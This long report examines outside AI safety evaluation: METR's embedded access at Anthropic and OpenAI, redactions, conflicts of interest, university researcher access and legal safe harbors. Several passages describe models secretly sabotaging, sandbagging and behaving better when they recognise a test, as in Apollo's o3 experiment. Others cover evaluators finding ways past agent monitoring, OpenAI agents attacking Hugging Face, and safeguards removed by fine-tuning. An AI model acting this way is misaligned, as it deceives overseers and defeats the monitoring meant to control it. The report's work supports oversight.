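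In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked developers to embed several evaluation organisations with different viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements. This would help only if the organisations really differed. Bak-Coleman points out that many of the Forum's members have overlapping staff and funders. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman counts the Center for Democracy and Technology among the exceptions.

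Testing the evaluators would be a more direct way to find shared blind spots. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic science, where examiners receive simulated cases mixed in with real ones and aren't told which are which. In an AI version, the people running the test could plant known flaws in a model and see which ones each team finds. If teams with former developer staff found more, their inside knowledge would be worth the conflict of interest it brings. Any flaws that every team missed would show where the field needs different people.

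## METR: an outside evaluator working inside Anthropic

Benton and Engels left AI developers to join METR, which has since placed some of its own staff inside Anthropic. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access to its internal tools similar to that of its own staff. They can examine records that querying a model would not reveal. But Anthropic chose them, can end the arrangement, and can remove confidential information from what they publish.

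### From ARC Evals to reviews of risk reports

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. According to METR's *Updates*, the plan to separate dates from September 2023 and the new name, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, from that December. The team had tested GPT-4 and Claude with limited access. METR later asked people not to call this work an audit, because the tests were informal pilots and gave it no oversight of the companies.

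In January 2025 METR argued that testing a model just before its release was not enough, because the model could be dangerous earlier. It began to examine companies' arguments that their models were safe. Its first such review, in October 2025, covered an Anthropic report on sabotage, the danger that a model might secretly work against the company using it. METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. It tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on this private evidence.

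METR (2025) then planned regular assessments of each company as a whole, which it would combine into public reports on the industry. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 and commented on the material Anthropic had removed from the public version. The same month, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

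Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. In an outside review in May 2026, METR objected that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse, and that METR's own earlier research had found people's answers to such surveys unreliable (METR, 2026). Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

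METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. METR published a second review to reflect corrections Anthropic planned, but recommended that readers use the first, which judged the report as originally written.

The report also relied on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic kept private. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

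### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* applied the company-wide approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and the company then decided what private information METR could use in the public report.

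The companies could not veto the public report itself. They got a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR had more freedom than under some earlier agreements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

However, until a company had approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without public notice. A fifth company could have joined and then left after seeing worrying findings from METR, without readers knowing. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, a report on the remaining ones will make the industry look safer than it is.

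METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that needing good relations with the companies had made it less willing to contest redactions and was one reason for the silent exit. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main findings. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

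Avoiding comparisons between companies is a greater loss to readers than leaving out a weak claim, which is ordinary editing. A customer or regulator would want to know which company had the worst monitoring. METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

### Donations, free tokens and personal ties

METR gets most of its income from donors such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, and a small part from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It accepts no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers, who could otherwise fund the people who check their work.

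METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessments. In one disclosure, which SE Gyges quotes, METR wrote that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff.

One such tie drew attention after METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That rules out one conflict, but it also matters when he and OpenAI began discussing the seat.

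METR also depends on AI developers for free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and sell the use of their models. METR uses these tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. If a company stopped providing free tokens, METR's donors could pay for more of its model use, but they could not buy access to a model that the company refused to share.

### Short tests and access by consent

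Even evaluators with access often have little time. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model and soon reached its usage limit. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes three weeks and the evaluator gets four days. It can then do about a fifth of the work:

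4 ÷ 21 = 19%

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short and access is limited because the arrangement is voluntary. Companies choose whether to share their private models, he said, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

Companies also need to trust evaluators with secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. This protects the developer but means fewer METR colleagues can check the work. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

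More time with a finished model would not solve every problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught what led to the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it is an evaluator that wants embedded access, but a test of a finished model cannot show whether anyone was watching it during training.

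### How METR came to work inside Anthropic

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access employees have. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess alignment during training as well as in finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for other companies.

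Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR the promised access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company also gave the six METR employees equipment and a workspace.

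Anthropic uses this arrangement because it wants to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them. Some of the information could help malicious users, and some, such as how much computing power the company uses in training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study this material and publish their conclusions with whatever evidence they can share.

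For METR's November assessment of AI-driven research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic therefore couldn't make METR present a heavily redacted report as complete, but it could still redact the evidence for a conclusion.

### What OpenAI has promised and done

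Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12 to give outside evaluators "employee level" access too. Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it also gives OpenAI some control over when bad news appears.

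METR had meanwhile tested OpenAI's monitoring system, as it had Anthropic's. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks looking for ways past the system and found new vulnerabilities, which METR announced on October 22.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded assessments. Each gets the access OpenAI considers necessary for its task. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. METR can choose its own priorities within that run and examine saved versions of the model and records from the monitoring system. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

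Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether OpenAI could detect such behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo might be able to establish this from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions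 of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Goodfire, which studies models' internals, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

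Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. That seems right, because an evaluator restricted to a selected training run cannot follow a problem into another part of the company as an employee might. The terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* do provide for conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods.

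### The October review: agreement without confidence

Five days after Anthropic announced the embedding, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed little risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended aims. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

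METR agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would have prevented it. A more capable model could therefore remove the main reason for agreement even if nothing else changed. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could warn readers of this without revealing the examples, but readers still can't judge how serious the examples were.

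### The November assessment: twice as fast

On November 5, METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

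METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

One basis for the estimate was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly the score had risen since October 2025 with its earlier rate:

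recent points per year ÷ earlier points per year = 1.9

The score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

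METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace had doubled, other factors alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times its old pace.

AP (2026) summarised METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and described METR as "an independent monitoring group". METR's report opened with a notice that its staff had been free to state their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

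### What readers can check

Epoch publishes its own capabilities index, so anyone can measure how quickly the scores of Anthropic's released models have risen and compare the result with METR's. Readers can also question METR's choice of October 2025 as the dividing line, or its reasons for preferring 1.9 to 1.4.

Outsiders can't run models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses one called Model 2, which scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of whether a model could substitute for its researchers. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had scored 54.8%. Without access to Model 2, outsiders can't check whether it deserves the higher score.

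The 80% estimate is even harder to check, because it depends on judgements about what happened inside the company. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. A sceptic can't try a different interpretation without the evidence, whereas critics of the research on trading signals had public code and data.

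Liam Byrne, chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the report in late November. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026). She acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. In the letter, she did not offer the committee a confidential reading either, which might have allowed some outside checking without helping competitors.

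METR's access corrected one misleading impression. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but by less than a factor of two. The confidential version that METR read was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from figures in the confidential version that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", though the latter was literally true.

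In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the November assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of Anthropic's public report alone could not have known that METR interpreted the private evidence this way.

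The review was also slow compared with the technology, appearing almost four months after July 15. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made about seven and a half months of progress at the old rate while readers waited for an assessment of the July models. Permanent access could shorten the delay if METR reports on current systems instead of waiting for Anthropic's next risk report.

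### Too close, too small and removable at will

SE Gyges published an attack on Amodei's proposal in September. At the time, Anthropic had not yet given METR the new access. Gyges objected that METR was too closely tied to Anthropic, had too few staff and would keep its position only as long as Anthropic wanted.

Gyges argued that if METR were held to the rules for accountants, it might have to withdraw because of its staff's personal relationships with people at Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would not normally be allowed to audit it. METR's policy of disclosing the conflicts it can't remove is a weaker safeguard, because a reader who learns of a close friendship still can't tell whether it affected a judgement. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be a cheap way to test whether the policy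 works.

According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials replied that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. This explains why such ties are common, but they could still be harmful.

Gyges also traced some of METR's money back to investors in Anthropic who are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, the foundation that supports Epoch. Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the research organisation RAND, which gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but acknowledges having no proof. The connection is indirect, and METR has many other donors. But METR's published ban on donations from frontier developers' employees does not mention investors, who may also gain if an evaluator makes a company look safe.

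METR's reports are better evidence of whether it is independent than its social connections are. In May, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic gave it more access in October, and METR then criticised the company again that month. This record makes it unlikely that METR was simply protecting its friends or that Anthropic punished it for criticism.

But in all three reviews of the 2026 risk reports, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low. This may be because the conclusion was correct each time. The record can't show what would happen if METR decided a model was too dangerous to use. Anthropic would then have much more to lose from publication, and METR might expect to lose its access.

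The complaint about numbers is easier to assess. Gyges cited a figure of about 35 METR employees, only some of whom worked directly on evaluations, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. In the November assessment, two and a half full-time evaluators over about 11 weeks put in:

2.5 × 11 = 27.5 person-weeks

That is about half a year's work for one person, which is enough to investigate a specific question, such as how much AI speeds up research, but not to monitor everything Anthropic does with its models.

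METR's new funding of $71 million should help. Before computing and other costs, it would pay about 178 people for a year at $400,000 each, near the middle of the salary range in METR's March job advert. Finding that many qualified evaluators without close ties to AI companies may be harder than paying them. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face and other organisations. More evaluators could cover more of Anthropic's work, although each would still need the company's permission.

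Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company. This addresses some of the worry that METR is too close to Anthropic, but unlike a bank examiner, METR still can't demand access that Anthropic refuses. After a harsh report, Anthropic could keep METR as an evaluator but give it fewer records, which the public would be less likely to notice than METR's removal.

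Amodei has called for safety legislation, while the White House preferred in September to let the industry regulate itself. Curi quotes Henry Papadatos, head of the nonprofit SaferAI, as saying that the companies' voluntary efforts were good but depended on "their goodwill". METR tentatively planned another assessment of several companies for late 2026. Even without a law, METR could make these arrangements somewhat harder to abandon by naming the participants at the start and announcing any withdrawal.

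## University safety research: lost staff, limited access and legal risk

Few university researchers have access like METR's at Anthropic. Most study commercial AI models through ordinary customer accounts, under terms that forbid many safety tests. Universities have also been losing AI researchers to companies that can pay far more. Even a university that kept all its staff would still need deeper access to the models and permission to attack them in tests.

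### Who leaves for industry

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, used a statistical model based on nearly seven million papers. They found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to companies. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders report in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that, in this study, very highly cited researchers with about five years' experience had 100 times as great a chance of leaving for a company within a year as ten-year veterans with average citations.

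These groups differ in career length and citations, so the figure doesn't show how much either one matters. It also doesn't show how many people leave. For example, if 0.05% of the average veterans moved in a given year, 5% of the young stars would move.

The study covers AI research in general, and safety researchers may behave differently. Someone who chose the field to protect the public may care less about pay, or may believe, as Irving once did, that a developer is the best place to do the work. Safety researchers can also leave universities for a government institute or a nonprofit such as METR, and a count of moves to industry would not include them.

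Concern about the brain drain predates ChatGPT. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) measured moves between universities and companies. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau records of their jobs and pay. By 2019, 68% of them worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*. The top 1% of earners in industry made $1.94 million a year, while top academic salaries were about $392,000.

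Researchers who moved permanently to industry published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents. This shift makes outside scrutiny harder, because a patent describes an invention, and outsiders would not learn from it that a safeguard had failed.

Publishing good work also makes a researcher easier to recruit. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of joining a top company within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. The researchers estimate that such moves reduce the number of public papers by about 1,000 a year in AI and 2,000 a year in other areas of computer science.

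Some academics have avoided choosing between academia and industry by working part-time for a company while keeping their university posts and teaching. Professors disagree about whether these joint posts have become rarer, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025).

### Proposals for keeping researchers

Schneier and Sanders think universities should stop trying to match companies' pay for star researchers. They propose raising pay for graduate students and junior researchers and limiting its growth for prominent professors. They also want universities to work on public projects such as Apertus, a Swiss language model whose code, weights, training data and development process are open. Under their proposal, promotion committees would reward researchers for advising governments or maintaining free software, and universities would protect researchers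 from corporate and political pressure.

Their evidence that freedom can make up for money is a finding about companies. Research jobs in industry that allow publication attract people for roughly 20% less than similar jobs that forbid it. That discount would not close the gap with universities. Akcigit and colleagues found that earnings rose 63% for people who moved to industry, relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. If an academic job pays 100, the company job pays about 163, and a 20% discount brings it to:

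163 × 0.8 = 130

A university that could hire at the same discount would still have to pay about 30% more than it does now. The proposals would probably help junior researchers, whose pay is cheaper to raise, more than the top researchers that companies want most.

Companies can also be better places to do some kinds of research. One reader of Schneier on Security commented that faculty at an elite American university had cooperated surprisingly little, and that teamwork was much healthier at the large industrial laboratory where the reader worked next. The reader also thought many people leave universities because companies often do the most innovative work. This is one person's experience, but higher university pay would not keep a researcher who leaves for that reason.

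### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these papers, 1,178 concerned safety or reliability. The researchers divided credit for joint work, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half an OpenAI paper.

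Companies did not neglect safety in general. It was the subject of 16% of their papers and 12% of the universities' papers. But the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that arise once people use a model:

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
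|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Companies came closest to matching the universities on accuracy, where paying customers notice problems quickly. This fits the researchers' view that commercial incentives shape what companies study. The researchers also blame a focus on existential risk, which they think directs attention to the model rather than to how people use it.

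However, the count leaves out the tests in system cards. It also covers only six universities, and a keyword search can miss relevant papers that use other words. The companies may have studied these risks more than the table shows, though outsiders often can't repeat their tests.

Universities also published little on these and similar high-risk topics, which made up 6% of their papers and 4% of the companies'. One reason is that the companies hold the records of how people use their models and what goes wrong. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited samples of this data with privacy protections. Accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest.

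Company papers also averaged more citations, at 78 each against 22 for university papers. But companies may be publishing less. The number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding back work for competitive reasons. The count ends in March 2025, so it can't show whether the decline continued.

### What a researcher can test at each level of access

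Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 hard questions about computer security and it answers 10 correctly. She wants to know whether the model lacks the knowledge, refuses to use it, or is sandbagging, the evaluators' term for deliberately doing badly.

A university researcher with black-box access can vary the questions and read the answers. If the developer also shows her the model's chain of thought, she may find a sign that the model held back. She could rule out refusals with a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, but not with the public version. The public version's usage limits may also stop her from asking enough questions for a reliable result.

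Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call the next level grey-box access. It gives a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. This helps with rare behaviour. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a dangerous request once in 1,000 tries. A researcher who asks 1,000 times still has this chance of never seeing it:

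0.999^1,000 = 37%

If she can see the probabilities, she can read the 0.1% directly from a single query.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen examples. The researcher could train the model on 50 of her questions with correct answers and test it on the other 50. If its score on the new questions rose from 10% to 60%, the model probably had most of the knowledge already, because 50 examples are unlikely to teach that much. She could also check whether the safeguards still work after the extra training. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which outsiders removed safeguards through companies' own fine-tuning services.

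Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as part of white-box access, although a company can offer it without revealing the model's weights. Full white-box access also lets the researcher record the model's activations. She could give the model pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the situation looks like a test or real use, and find the pattern of activations that separates them. She could then look for that pattern while the model answers her security questions and, if it appears, suppress it to see whether the answers change.

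Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with Brundage's organisation AVERI, argues that such methods have become necessary because models increasingly recognise tests. In an experiment with OpenAI's model o3, Apollo deleted passages of reasoning in which the model speculated that it was in a test. The rate at which o3 secretly broke rules or misled people rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When Apollo inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could not edit the model's reasoning would have seen little more than half of the misbehaviour:

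13.2 ÷ 24.2 = 55%

Reading a model's reasoning is also not enough to tell whether it is aware of being tested. When Anthropic tested its model Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being in a test in 0.8% of cases, and its activations suggested unstated awareness in a further 6.5%. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to get the same access as a developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it.

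Apollo's experiment is good evidence that black-box tests can understate a problem, although Apollo, as an evaluator, would benefit from this rule. The main argument against deeper access is security. Charnock and colleagues warn that word probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design, and that an evaluator who studies the safeguards could leak ways around them. They think developers can manage most of these risks by letting evaluators run approved analyses through a controlled interface, without giving them the weights.

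Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine the type of access with how much the developer explains about the model. They suggest AL1 (black-box access and minimal information) for small updates and AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information) for large jumps in ability. The length of access also matters. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave at least one outside evaluator between two and three weeks with GPT-5, including versions without the usual safeguards. The companies chose these evaluators, and most university groups are not among them.

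### Company programmes and open-weight models

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give outside safety researchers free credits to use their models. In July 2025 each typically offered up to $1,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), though Anthropic sometimes gave more. This is enough for many short tests but not for long tasks. On FrontierMath Erdős, where a model may spend $300 on each of the 68 conjectures, $1,000 would cover about three.

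The credits gave researchers ordinary access under each company's usual policies. OpenAI also sold a fine-tuning service to the public. Anthropic had once given Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, access similar to an employee's, but this was an individual arrangement that other researchers could not simply apply for.

Researchers who depend on a company's resources also have less freedom. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests were still at most partly independent if they did not control the computing power and model access they needed.

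Open-weight models avoid this problem because researchers can run them on their own computers, fine-tune them and study their activations without asking anyone. In July 2025 DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI offered the weights of their frontier models for download, although the Future of Life Institute found no mentoring or funding for outside safety researchers at any of them. Google and xAI had released the weights of only weaker models. A university could therefore study DeepSeek's best model in far more depth than Anthropic's, even though Anthropic did much more to support outside researchers.

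The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still includes support for outside research in the category where companies did worst. A panel of seven experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest grade in that category, a D+. The grade also reflects the companies' own safety research, internal monitoring and plans for existential risk, so it is only a rough guide to how they treat outside researchers.

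### How a safety test can break the rules

To use a closed model, a researcher has to open an account and accept the company's terms of service. These usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards or to produce hateful or dangerous material, which is what a red-teamer tries to do. If the company notices, it can close her account, and she loses access for her other projects too. A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists points out that researchers can study content on much of the web without an account, but not on AI platforms.

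Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. One of the people suspended was the artist Reid Southen, who had shown with Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted work. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company blocked his credit cards and email addresses.

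A lawsuit is less likely but could cost far more. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits against people who use a computer without authorisation or go beyond what its owner allowed, and a developer could argue that a researcher who broke its terms did this. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who get around technical protections for copyrighted works. How either law applies to attacks on AI models is unsettled. Longpre and colleagues' examples of legal threats against researchers come mainly from computer security and social media. However, OpenAI did accuse The New York Times of hacking over how the newspaper tested ChatGPT for its copyright case.

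Fear of punishment can change research even if no company punishes anyone. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers study milder problems than they otherwise would, or share serious flaws only with close colleagues. This evidence comes from informal conversations with people who went ahead with their research. It leaves out anyone who gave up, so it may understate the effect.

### The safe-harbor proposal and its adoption

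Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises. One was a legal safe harbor, under which a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Those rules would typically require researchers to report a flaw promptly, keep the details confidential for a set time (usually 90 days), and leave other users' data alone. Someone other than the company would ultimately decide what counts as good faith.

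Under a technical safe harbor, the company would also try not to suspend such researchers. It could let universities or other trusted bodies approve them in advance and give them accounts that the company can trace to the approving body. Otherwise, it could let anyone it suspends appeal, ideally to independent reviewers.

Criminals might pretend to be researchers to gain the proposed protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on how a person behaves, so someone who misuses a model can't claim it afterwards. This works well for testing whether a chatbot makes racist remarks, but less well for biological weapons, because a later ruling can't take back instructions the model has already given. For the most dangerous subjects, the proposal would be safer with approval in advance.

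After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI adopted part of it by extending its existing protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research", although it was not entirely clear which activities this covered. Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research at the time, and kept sole discretion over who counted as acting in good faith. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

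In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, announced a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, and to support the researcher if someone else does. The US Justice Department had said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's legal chief, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. For example, a study of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may not count as security research.

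The standard protects researchers only from companies that adopt it. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI selects its own network of red-teamers and assigns their work. Anthropic tells researchers in its terms to do only what is needed to prove a flaw exists, and to coordinate with the company on when to publish. Neither company answered CyberScoop's questions. A university lawyer checking whether a planned test was legally safe would therefore still have to read each developer's terms.

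### Whether the important work needs a frontier model

Better access to the newest models would matter less if the most valuable safety research did not need them. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving argues that AI companies' safety teams explore a fairly narrow range of strategies. He attributes this partly to groupthink and partly to the companies' strengths. Research that requires full-scale reinforcement learning or white-box access to the newest models is easiest inside a company, so staff there can come to see it as the most important. Irving doubts that these strategies will be enough and thinks outside groups might find others that work.

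He was about to start his own nonprofit, so he had a stake in the argument. The counts of papers only partly support it. Company papers do cluster around alignment and testing, but papers on alignment could still try many different ideas.

Apollo's results support the opposite view. More capable models are likely to be better at recognising tests and at hiding that they recognise them. A method that catches an older open-weight model misbehaving may therefore fail on a newer model, and the researcher would not know unless someone tried it on that model.

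How much this matters depends on the research question. Tests on DeepSeek's model can't show that Claude is safe, but researchers can use that model to develop a way of detecting deception, which others can then try on Claude. Outsiders with ordinary accounts can also find serious flaws in commercial models. Longpre and colleagues list discoveries that outsiders made after models were released, including safeguards that failed when users wrote in languages with little training data. A company's own team could have found that flaw more easily because it had better access, but only if it had thought to look. Irving's argument is strongest for work of this kind, where new ideas matter more than access.

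### Fellowships paid for by developers

Developers also pay for some outside research. OpenAI gave $10 million in grants for alignment research in 2023. Anthropic runs a fellowship, and in mid-2025 it and Google DeepMind supplied many of the mentors for MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers.

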